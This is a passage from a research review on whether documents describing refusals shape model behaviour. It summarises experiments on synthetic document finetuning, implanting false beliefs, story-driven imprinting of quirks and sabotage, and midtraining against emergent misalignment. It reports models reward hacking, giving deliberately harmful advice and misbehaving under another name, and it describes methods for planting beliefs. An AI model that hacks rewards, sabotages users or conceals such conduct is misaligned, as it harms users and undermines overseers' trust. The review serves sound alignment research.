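where sentiment runs from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model that had not read about Pangolin wrote increasingly cheerful reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model that had read about it was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and earned about 9.2. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes writes, and the description presumably made German replies common enough for training to find them. Articles about refusal might help in the same way with a kind of harmful request that a model almost never refuses. For requests it already refuses now and then, reinforcement learning would have something to work with anyway.

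### Telling a model one thing and showing it another

Nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions of Pangolin. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) studied refusal using descriptions that conflicted with demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on exchanges in which an assistant refused to give advice about 12 body parts, for example on how to deal with an infected ear, but gave advice about 12 objects, such as a broken chair. Every refusal began with "Sorry" and every helpful answer with "Sure".

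The training data also contained statements about four other body parts and four other objects, which never appeared in the exchanges. For half of them, the statements said that the assistant should give advice, and for the other half, that it should refuse. Each statement came in 200 phrasings. The researchers measured

effect = s × ( log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] − log [p₀(Sure) / p₀(Sorry)] )

where p is the probability from the model trained on everything, p₀ is the probability from a model trained only on the exchanges, and s is +1 if the statements called for advice and −1 if they called for refusal. A positive effect means that the statements moved the model in the direction they described.

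Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), which multiplies the odds of the described reply by e^0.58, or about 1.8. Meinke and Evans compare this to the chance of "Sure" rising from 1% to 3%. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises 1% to only about 1.8%, so rounding probably made the effect look larger than it was. At either 1.8% or 3%, the assistant would still refuse nearly every question about an infected ear.

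The experiment used questions about ears rather than harmful requests, and the researchers looked only at the first word of the reply. It is still a good guide to what happens when an article describes an exception to a pattern in the transcripts. If a model were trained on transcripts in which an assistant refuses every request for a phishing email, and on an article explaining that assistants may write mock ones for a bank's security team, it would probably refuse the security team too.

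The same shift in odds makes more difference to an undecided model. If a model refuses half of the requests of some kind, multiplying the odds by 1.8 takes it to 64%. The second experiment in *Tell, Don't Show* started nearer the middle. Models read profiles of teachers in which, for example, 80% of those from European countries were men. They also read statements that almost all teachers in one particular country, such as Italy, which was missing from the profiles, were women. The statements shifted the log-odds of a female teacher by 1.46 in Llama-2 7B, enough to turn a 20% chance into about 52%. The shift in the largest GPT-3 model was 0.52, which would turn 20% into about 30%.

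Some effect remained when the statements mentioned only a country's largest cities and the prompt named the country, so the models weren't just associating words that had appeared together. The shift grew surprisingly little with model size, from 0.31 in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters to 0.52 in a model more than 400 times as large.

### Documents about reward hacking

Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking tested conduct that developers worry about. Hu and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which Claude often hacks its rewards and another in which it never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so if the models trained on them moved in opposite directions, the cause had to be what the documents claimed about Claude.

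The test tasks tempted the model to cut corners. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and the model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down known problems. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a hacking Claude, but fell to 3.5% when the documents were about a well-behaved Claude instead. In Claude Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two of the other models each failed to respond to one of the sets. The smallest often wandered off the task, which may be why the good documents didn't help it, but the researchers couldn't explain why the other model failed to respond.

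A developer who describes refusals is describing good conduct, so the decreases are more relevant than the increases. Rates that were already low fell by roughly a quarter. The method also made it easier for the descriptions to have an effect. The two sets held 92 million and 150 million tokens, the models went through them three times, and a scratchpad let the models write down what they remembered before acting. The researchers list the volume of text as a main limitation, although most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens.

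The models also learned claims incidental to the main message. Before training, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its scratchpads. The documents about a well-behaved Claude raised this to 2.2%, even as the hacking itself declined. The researchers believe this happened because some of those documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. An article explaining that assistants decline phishing requests because their makers fear lawsuits could similarly teach a model both to refuse and to care about lawsuits.

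Realistic post-training removed nearly all the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. Milder effects sometimes survived. Models trained on text about a well-behaved Claude still hacked less after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies, but not after supervised training on conversations.

### Beliefs that survive an argument

Acting on a fact presumably requires believing it, in whatever sense a language model believes things. A forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by testing many of these tendencies at once. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents per fact and the same number of ordinary web pages.

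One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

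The models used most of the implanted facts in their work and held on to them when challenged. The original model also used the facts when given a carefully written system prompt, but it often gave them up when challenged. Standard probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these detected all but the most plausible falsehoods.

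Training on facts that contradict basic science produced inconsistent behaviour. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The oven software looks nothing like the training documents, so these results are good evidence that models can act on knowledge they learned from articles. However, a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F sets the oven to that temperature because the user wants a good cake. Believing that AI systems decline phishing requests gives it no such reason to decline, unless it also sees itself as one of those systems and acts as they do. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they note that safety applications may need beliefs about values.

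### Facts that models know but don't use

Later experience suggests that getting a model to believe a fact is often easier than getting it to use that fact. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* collects notes by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the experiments behind these notes, models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly, then ignored it in the test where it mattered.

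The researchers got better results by matching the documents more closely to the test. In their example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a particular kind of program, but a document about the rules for exactly that kind of program might. Putting the test prompts themselves in front of the training documents worked best. With some models, though, this made replies read like web pages and badly damaged the models' ability to chat, so the researchers largely stopped doing it.

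They also dropped two precautions that Slocum and colleagues had taken to keep models from mentioning the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They left out the special tag at the start of each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web text. This makes sense if the aim is for the model to recall a fact more often, but it is risky with refusal, because a model that associates every mention of a bank with fraud will turn away honest customers.

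Some of the damage may come from training on documents after a model is already an assistant. A commenter on the notes described experiments with Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, in which SDF came before supervised fine-tuning. The commenter reported that the resulting model acted on the implanted knowledge and was as capable as a model without that knowledge.

Implanted beliefs also spread unevenly to related ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters adjusted its related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed some that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs unchanged more reliably, but didn't always update the related ones. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions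 further from the training topics, though the training still affected their results on a later test of gender bias. Articles about phishing may therefore do little to change how a model handles requests for forged invoices, and even less for malware. A developer would need to test those requests to find out.

### A head start on later training

A description that doesn't change behaviour by itself may still make demonstrations more effective. Imran and colleagues took Pangolin and Albatross from the earlier experiments and added Axolotl, a chatbot whose words begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of all three, then trained it in seven rounds on answers with a steadily rising share of vowel-initial words. After four rounds, about half the words in the model's own answers began with a vowel. A copy not fine-tuned on the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach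 that share. The descriptions did not help the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The researchers think the model worked out from the examples that it was supposed to be Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl more often during the early rounds, which supports this explanation, but it did so less and less after the second round, while its answers kept becoming more like Axolotl's. The comparison copy had read no descriptions at all, so having read about vowels could also explain some of the head start. A third copy, trained on documents about vowels that mention no chatbot, would help settle whether it does.

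In another test, the researchers put example answers in the prompt and asked the models for their name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing answers in German, up from 49% with no examples. Neither model managed this for the other two chatbots. The inference may therefore work only for some behaviours, and nobody yet knows which.

Refusal is at least a more familiar behaviour than avoiding consonants. Li and colleagues needed less fine-tuning data when they used documents about a Model Spec, which suggests that such documents can also give a model a head start on safer conduct.

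### One direction added to everything

Meinke and Evans suggested two ways a fact that isn't in the prompt could affect the reply. The model might retrieve the fact when a relevant prompt arrives, or it might have inferred the consequences during training and stored the conclusion.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside Google's Gemma 3 12B for an answer. They used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If h is the original output of part of the network, the add-on changes it to h + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is a list of numbers that depends on the text x. In principle, Δ(x) could point in a different direction for every text. In most of their tasks it hardly varied, so that

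h + Δ(x) ≈ h + c(x)v

where v is one fixed direction and c(x) is a number that sets how far to move along it. The direction was much the same for training examples and for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

In one task, the model learned to choose the safer of two options and could then describe itself as cautious. The words most closely associated with v in that task included "cautious", terms for lowering or reducing in several languages, and "clarinet". The researchers then discarded the add-on and trained a single fixed direction from scratch. This direction produced out-of-context reasoning at least as well as the add-on, except in a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed.

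A constant push fits a stored conclusion better than a lookup. But all of these tasks trained the model on examples and tested whether it could describe what it had learned, which is the reverse of reading a description and acting on it. If descriptions of refusal also add a general direction, such as caution, they would make a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Researchers could check this by training one copy of the model on articles about refusals and another on transcripts of refusals, then comparing the directions the two copies learn.

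### Teaching a model that AI systems decline phishing requests

A developer who wanted a model to act on the statement "AI systems decline phishing requests" should paraphrase it as well as repeat it. Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrasing only a tenth of the data was enough for the trained model to beat the untrained one. Word order also matters. They found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "Smith was the mayor" doesn't become more likely to produce "Smith" after "The mayor was called". Some documents should therefore put the request for a bank email before the refusal, as in a real conversation.

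The documents should vary in more than wording. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made almost no difference when they asked the model directly about the implanted fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other contexts. A developer who checks the training only by asking whether AI systems write phishing emails could easily miss this benefit. Documents with a setting, such as a news report or a textbook chapter, also worked better than plain explanation of the same total length. Variety takes deliberate effort. The Apollo researchers found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data.

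Beliefs about isolated facts usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The documents worked better when they stated the fact clearly and didn't contradict one another, and realism mattered much less. An article in which the AI plainly declines to write the email should therefore work better than one that leaves the outcome in doubt. Hu and colleagues used far more text to change behaviour, so a few million tokens may instil the belief without producing the refusals.

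The claim that AI systems decline phishing requests is plausible and often true, so plausibility should not be an obstacle to implanting it. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts, the probability the model gave a fact beforehand predicted their success fairly well, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most of their measures. "No AI system has ever written a phishing email" would be a poor choice, because the web contains reports of AI systems writing them. However, the model may already treat a plausible claim as true, and then more articles can help only by making the model more likely to draw on the claim or by tying it to the model's own conduct.

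Larger models are probably better at making that connection, though the evidence is mixed. Larger models did better in the experiments with invented chatbots, and GPT-4o got a head start from descriptions, but GPT-4o mini did not. Among the models trained on documents about reward hacking, the larger ones reasoned more about reward, but their behaviour showed no clear trend with size. When Meinke and Evans set descriptions against demonstrations, size made little difference. A large model may therefore be more likely to apply an article about phishing to a new kind of request, but still follow the transcripts when the two conflict.

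The hardest condition to meet is a cue in the prompt. Models were much more likely to act like Pangolin when the prompt contained the name. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) puts the facts themselves in the prompt, after training the model on documents that treat such facts as true. The model believed the facts more firmly than with prompting alone, but gave them up under pressure more readily than after ordinary SDF. A developer could likewise state the rule about phishing in the system prompt, but a persistent user might then talk the model out of it.

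Someone who wants a phishing email will ask for a message that looks like it's from First County Bank, without mentioning phishing or AI systems. The model has to recognise the request as phishing, which most large models can do, and then recognise itself as one of the AI systems in the articles. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the second step with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that the article might be about him. Whether a model makes the same connection depends partly on which character it takes itself to be.

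## Which characters a model takes after

Every description of a refusal includes a character who refuses. The character who declines to write a phishing email, for example, might be Claude, an unnamed AI system or, in many stories, a human.

*Story Imprinting* provides the most detailed evidence on which characters a model takes after. Its main experiments used stories about people, without any AIs. Its tests measured harmful advice, preferences, moral opinions and harmless quirks, but not refusal of harmful requests.

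### Helpers who turn on rude people

For each story, a language model wrote a dialogue in which one person helps another, then added narration around it. In most of the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned chat models on exchanges in which a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it, so the assistant is the story's author and never a character in it.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 stories about everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 100 of them, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the rest, everyone is polite and the advice is good. Another model then played the user in conversations on new subjects, such as insulin doses and mortgages. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A copy trained only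 on the polite stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

The 16% may overstate how much sabotage the assistant learned, because an assistant that drops its safe advice after an insult might just be giving in to an angry user. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. For example, a user who once had a serious reaction to a painkiller asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and ibuprofen is related to that painkiller. The model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the unsafe option. A model trained on 2,000 chose it between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the scenario. GPT-4.1 can clearly learn sabotage from human characters, but 100 stories may have taught it mostly to give in to angry users.

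These stories quote the harmful advice, so the model had examples to imitate. The second experiment is closer to described behaviour. Its characters help well with both spreadsheets and emotional support. They never say which they prefer, but the narration includes hints of a preference, such as a character's fingers pausing mid-keystroke when a spreadsheet question comes up. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narrator named a preference.

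When asked which of two tasks it would rather do, Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after training on stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, and 16% after training on stories about helpers who disliked them. Without this training, it chose the task 36% of the time. The shift extended to choices between tasks that were not in the stories, such as solving a hard Sudoku or picking a romance novel to suit someone's mood. No character in the stories makes such a choice, so the model must have inferred the preference and applied it to the assistant.

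### Bees, crows and university sweatshirts

The researchers next asked which characters the assistant copies most. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about helpful, polite characters and half about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters abruptly start talking about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The quirks are deliberately silly so that if an assistant brings up bees when a user says "don't", it almost certainly got the habit from the stories.

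The assistant copied the helpful characters in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive ones in about 10%. The assistant takes more from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. The table shows how often it copied each group in several such comparisons.

| Rival characters | Model | More like the assistant | Less like the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or dismissive | Kimi-K2.6 | about 50% | about 10% |
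| Giving help or seeking it | Kimi-K2.6 | about 30% | about 20% |
| Elite or non-elite university | GPT-4.1 | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Elite or non-elite university | Kimi-K2.6, lower learning rate | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Elite or non-elite university | Kimi-K2.6, higher learning rate | 26.5% | 23.3% |

The model had also learned the dismissive characters' quirk, and it mostly produced that quirk instead of the helpful characters' one when a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive. A sarcastic prompt similarly brought out the sarcastic characters' quirk, but prompts for two other character types mainly suppressed the helpful characters' quirk.

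The version most relevant to pretraining trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain documents with no chat format. A base model has no settled assistant character, so the researchers used sample dialogues in the prompt to introduce either a helpful, honest AI assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching TV. The assistant favoured the more assistant-like character in all five pairings. Fred favoured dismissive and sarcastic characters over helpful ones, though he still copied helpers more than people asking for help. The affinity effect therefore doesn't depend on chat-format training or on the model already having a settled assistant character.

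However, the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data. The base model also rarely showed the quirks when the trigger came in the user's first message. Both limits matter for refusal, because stories about refusals would make up a tiny part of pretraining and many harmful requests come in the first message.

The university experiment is the cleanest comparison. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the helper's university, on a sweatshirt or a mug for example, and filled it in only at the end. The two groups of stories therefore differed in the name of the university and the animal paired with it, and a second dataset swapped the animals. GPT-4.1 copied helpers from universities like Yale and MIT more than twice as often as helpers from universities like Wichita State. It copied the first group more often in all six variants,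 but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap almost disappeared at a higher learning rate.

Opinions carried over too. In another set of stories, one character argues for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. GPT-4.1 later sided with future generations in 55% of its free-form answers when the characters from elite universities had defended that view, and in 21% when the other characters had. The researchers aren't sure why. The assistant may resemble elite graduates only by accident, because it is an expert on so many topics, or modelling it as one may have been useful in post-training. A developer who writes stories about refusal may therefore not know all the features that make a character influential.

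### Selecting a persona or changing one

Marks and colleagues think the assistant is one of many personas a model learns in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines it. Their view allows for human influence on the assistant, since those personas include real and fictional people. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They also cite research which found that models' internal activity for the assistant is close to that for helpful human professionals.

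The stories are difficult to reconcile with the idea that a training example is evidence of the sort of character who would give that reply. A story written on request is evidence of an obliging storyteller, but not of how that storyteller treats rude people. Yet the assistant began to treat rude users as the characters had. The quirks are also too arbitrary to come from an existing persona. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain a familiar type of person who is kind, competent and talks about bees whenever someone says "don't".

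*Story Imprinting* suggests a different mechanism. Let S(x) be the model's internal state just after the trigger in text x. Training on the stories teaches

S(story) → quirk

and this carries over to S(chat) → quirk to the extent that the two states are similar. On this account, the model never has to conclude that it is the helper in the story. A chat simply has to put it in a similar state, and how the character behaved before the trigger affects that similarity.

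The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than they seem. The earlier explanation of descriptions treated the model as a mixture of characters, where a reply depends on how likely each character is and what each one does. The stories might change what helpful characters do, including the assistant, without changing how likely each character is. Neither work tests this inference. If it is right, post-training still determines what kind of character the assistant is, but later text can give that character new habits.

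*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers some support for selection. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct misbehaves much more widely. The researchers identified web documents associated with persona-like features inside two Gemma models. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs generated from them did. One interpretation in the paper is that the pairs tie a persona from pretraining to the assistant role without adding much new. If refusal works the same way, fine-tuning on real novels and news reports about people who won't take part in a crime might do little, even though such texts are plentiful.

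### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Anthropic's experiments show that a model can also fail to identify fully with the character its developer intended. One sign is that in the research sabotage test mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name, which Kutasov and colleagues had picked at random.

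Their explanation is that a different name separates the model from the character that safety training shaped and leaves it with its expectations from pretraining. Another possibility is that a scenario that mentions Claude looks more like a test, which might make the model behave better. The comparison also covers only one test. The result still matters in practice because companies that build products on a model often rename the assistant.

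After training on documents about Claude's constitution, models answer "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Kutasov and colleagues conclude from this that the model is "still not fully attaching to the Claude persona". The corresponding failure for refusal would be a model that describes Claude as declining to write phishing emails and then writes one. Their comparison doesn't show that this happens, because it covers models' answers about beliefs, not their responses to requests.

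The results suggest that a model can take after unnamed people in stories if they behave similarly to it, and that it won't necessarily take after a character that shares its name. This contrast seems odd, but part of the explanation may be that both effects are partial. The assistant did not adopt the helpful characters' quirk in about half of the conversations, and the constitution documents did improve Claude's conduct.

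### Who should do the refusing

None of these experiments changed who was refusing while keeping the refusals the same, and then measured how often the model refused harmful requests. Their implications for refusal data are therefore inferences.

Naming the model has the clearest drawback. The model can easily apply "Claude declines to write phishing emails" when the assistant is called Claude, but a bank might call the same assistant Penny. If the name-swap result extends to refusal, Penny could refuse less reliably. The model might also learn the sentence as a fact about Claude that doesn't affect what "you" do. Giving the refusing AI many different names, or none, should reduce both risks.

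A generic description, such as "AI assistants decline to write phishing emails", applies to a model under any name, as long as it identifies as an AI assistant. The documents that Tice and colleagues used were about AIs in general, and they changed the answers of models that were told only that they were AI assistants. In a related experiment, there was some transfer even when the prompt told the model to be an invented entity. Removing most text about AI from the training data moved the model's answers on personality tests closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. This suggests that a base model relies on text about AIs to fill in the details of that role.

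It isn't clear whether the character needs to be an AI. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. Refusal might be different, because people already have expectations about which requests an AI should turn down, whereas a habit of mentioning bees has nothing to do with being an AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, relied on a similar link between a trait and being an AI. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents claiming that empathy for animals and other non-human beings comes naturally to a well-trained AI assistant. The model scored higher on a test of compassion for animals than one trained on questions and answers with similar content, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claim about AI. The test doesn't measure refusal either, since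 a model that declines to discuss the scenarios scores poorly.

Until someone settles the question, it makes sense to write mostly about AI assistants and to choose any human characters with care. Suppose Marek asks a patient IT adviser for help with a mailing list, gets it, and then asks for the phishing email. Given the affinity effect, the adviser's polite refusal should influence the assistant more than a refusal from a surly clerk who never helps anyone. The adviser's earlier help also shows that the refusal depends on the request. Refusal stories would need plenty of harmless requests that the character fulfils, just as the bees-and-crows dataset included many stories without a trigger. Otherwise, the model might learn that helpful people refuse every request.

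By the same reasoning, a story could do harm if a character who resembles the assistant helps with a harmful request. A courteous, knowledgeable adviser who is happy to write a phishing email resembles the assistant much more than a gangster who writes one, and a filter that looks only for villains would miss the adviser. *Story Imprinting* raises the possibility that stories already in training data have this effect, but its experiments used synthetic stories, so nobody knows how much ordinary fiction has it.

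A transcript labelled "User" and "Assistant" avoids much of the problem. The refusal appears where the model will later write its own reply, so the model doesn't have to infer whether a story about Marek's adviser applies to it. Replacing the labels with names and roles, as in RefuseWeb, loses some of this advantage. If the affinity effect applies there too, a teacher refusing a student probably keeps more of the advantage than one friend refusing another.

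The label only partly solves the problem because the assistant's turn can contain more than one character. Claude Sonnet 4's safety training already used the assistant's turn, yet the model behaved worse under another name. In *Story Imprinting*, a system prompt alone made the assistant copy the dismissive characters instead of the helpful ones, with the labels unchanged. A developer who relies on transcripts would therefore do well to vary the assistant's name and the system prompt, so that the model learns to refuse under the name Penny as well as Claude.

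## Side-by-side comparisons of the formats

Most experiments on this subject change more than the format. Three come closer to a fair test because they change the documents' format but keep most other things the same. Their results favour different formats, and none compares the formats specifically on refusal of harmful requests.

### Documents with and without quoted replies

Post-training conversations can teach a useful skill and a harmful habit at once, and developers can't always separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to keep only the skill. They invented a token and midtrained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special mode marked by that token. After general training on chats, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice. The system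 prompts put the assistant in the special mode. The researchers hoped the model would attribute the bad advice to the mode and behave normally without the token.

The researchers made five versions of the fine-tuning data: the original, which contained bad advice, and four with the same advice in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English or in verse. These four gave the model a harmless writing style to learn. The styles carried over to ordinary prompts, but much of the bad advice did not.

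In one procedural document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest, ice and ibuprofen. A note explains that the reply plays down a possible heart attack, and that outside the special mode the AI would have told the user to get emergency help. A declarative document on the same subject might be an abstract stating that an AI in this mode reassures people with heart attack symptoms.

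When the token was absent, the model midtrained on procedural documents gave risky advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not midtrained on the documents. On six broader tests of misconduct, their average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively. Declarative documents also kept both rates well below those of a model with no intervention, but they and a mixture of the two types worked less well than procedural documents alone.

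All three versions had a budget of 300 million tokens for these documents, but they didn't have equally varied text to fill it with:

| Version | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 261.8 million | 300 million | 1.1 |
| Declarative | 140.1 million | 300 million | 2.1 |
| Combined, procedural half | 261.8 million | 150 million | 0.6 |
| Combined, declarative half | 140.1 million | 150 million | 1.1 |

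The declarative documents were shorter, so the declarative model trained on more of them, about 1.15 million counting repeats, against roughly 530,000 for the procedural model. If each document includes one statement that misconduct belongs to the special mode, the declarative model trained on that claim about twice as often, but with less variety in the wording. It isn't obvious which model this favours.

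The combined version is a partial check on the effect of repetition. It repeated almost nothing, so if repetition were the only problem with the declarative documents, it should have matched the procedural version. It didn't, which suggests that the quoted replies help. However, it contained only half as many quoted replies as the procedural version. To find out whether its declarative half contributed anything, the researchers would need a run with only 150 million procedural tokens. Cutting the procedural set to 140 million tokens and training on it twice would test repetition more directly.

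Chance could also account for a small difference. When the researchers retrained the procedural model on a fresh selection of documents, with the same budget, the two rates were 26% and 19% instead of 21% and 17%. They had also tuned the amount and type of data for this model, and their main experiments used procedural documents, so the settings may suit procedural documents better. The same method had little effect on a model with 30 billion parameters and mixed results on one with 550 billion, and nobody has compared the formats at those sizes.

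Some of the benefit doesn't depend on describing misconduct. The researchers wrote three sets of control documents. In two of them, the AI in the special mode steers every conversation to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the third, the mode changes nothing. The control documents lowered the rate of risky advice by about 9 points on average and the broader rate by about 13. The declarative documents may therefore do better than no documents partly because they mention a special mode, whatever they say happens in it.

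Quoted replies may help because they look like the later fine-tuning data. A model that has already read examples of an AI in the special mode dismissing chest pain will give such replies a higher probability in that mode, so the fine-tuning conversations have a lower loss and change the weights less. A description should raise that probability less than a quotation does. This explanation is a guess, and it is incomplete, because procedural documents about deception or about helping malicious users also reduced risky advice.

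### Too many documents about a rule with a condition

The same researchers varied the amount of procedural text from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Ten million tokens had almost no effect, and the best result came at 300 million. At 1.8 billion, the rate of risky advice rose back to 38% and the broader rate to 26%, though both were still below the rates without the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tentatively blame negation neglect, other researchers' term for the trouble models have learning negated and conditional statements from ordinary documents. Each document in the experiment shows an AI doing harm and also says that the harm happens only in the special mode. Beyond a certain amount of text, the model may learn the harm more thoroughly than the condition. The researchers haven't tested this explanation. One test would be to repeat the experiment with declarative documents, which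 contain no harmful replies to imitate. If those kept improving the model beyond 300 million tokens, the quoted harmful replies would be the likely cause.

A simple rule such as "AI assistants decline to write phishing emails" has no condition for a model to miss. If the rule adds "unless a bank's own security team needs a mock one for training", a model that learns conditions poorly might help everybody or nobody. Transcripts of both a refusal and the exception would at least show the model different replies to different requests.

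This model also learned a rather loose condition. Its rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51% when the system prompt said that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", which uses an ordinary word from the token's name but not the token itself. A much simpler method worked at least as well as midtraining. The researchers fine-tuned another model with system prompts saying that it deliberately gives harmful advice, then tested it without those prompts. That model gave risky advice less often than any of the midtrained models and did about as well on the broader tests.

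One of the six broader tests, StrongREJECT, measures refusal by scoring how far the model helps with 313 forbidden requests. But the comparison of formats averages this score with those from five tests of other things, such as the model's stated goals. A model could therefore improve on the average without refusing any more phishing requests.

### The same content as documents and as chats

Kutasov and colleagues came closest to changing only the format. They rewrote several sets of documents about Claude's constitution as chats, using the lightly rephrased documents as the assistant's answers, and trained separate models on each set of documents and on the corresponding chats.

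With every set, the model trained on documents recalled the constitution better and did better on a test of hallucination (made-up claims). On open-ended questions, it was only slightly ahead. The researchers think this is because open-ended questions test behaviour more than knowledge, and chats are good at teaching behaviour.

To explain the knowledge gap, the researchers suggest that a chat full of unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The hallucination result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the chat-trained model learned fewer facts and had to guess more often. Questions about unrelated subjects could distinguish the two, because the model should make things up there too if it has learned a habit of fabrication, but not if it has only learned less about the constitution. The researchers say they don't fully understand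 why documents work better.

The chats were also unnatural, because the answers to questions about values were lightly edited blog posts or podcast transcripts. More natural conversations might have taught the facts better, but their content would no longer have matched that of the documents.

It is unclear how much the advantage in knowledge affects conduct. Anthropic's experimental models that scored higher on recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve all three scores separately. In reinforcement learning, recall improved while scores on the open-ended questions did not.

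Most large models already know that AI assistants decline phishing requests, so a lack of knowledge is probably not the main problem with refusal. Documents may be the better way to teach a new and complicated policy, such as one on which security researchers may have working malware.

### Animal welfare reports and compassionate answers

In Anthropic's chats, the assistant only talked about its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents with chats that demonstrated the behaviour. In each chat, a user asked something that invited an answer with no concern for animals, and the assistant gave a compassionate one. The documents were mostly institutional reports and policy papers linking AI assistants with concern for animals. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 chats.

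On the researchers' test of compassion for animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the model trained on chats scored 40.4%. This result favours description, but the comparison is much less even than the others. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million from the chats. The chats supplied so few because their answers were short and the loss was computed only on those answers. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and present the result as a comparison of two ways of training rather than of two formats.

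Answer length may also have affected the scores. The test has 26 questions, and a language model checks each answer for points such as evidence of an animal's capacity for pain, trade-offs between courses of action and practical recommendations. The assistant's replies in the training chats averaged 74 tokens, about three sentences. A model trained to answer that briefly would miss many of these points, even if it gave animal welfare as much weight as the other model did.

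The effect of later training supports this suspicion. After 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals, the chat-trained model's score rose to 51.7%, nearly level with the other model's 52.2%. These examples are unlikely to have made the model more compassionate. The researchers suspect that structural differences between their chats and the later examples were responsible, and length would be one such difference.

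A refusal test could go wrong in a similar way. If the score depended on explaining the harm and suggesting an alternative, a model trained on reports about fraud might outscore one that had learned to say "I can't help with that", even though both refused.

### Short scenarios and long stories

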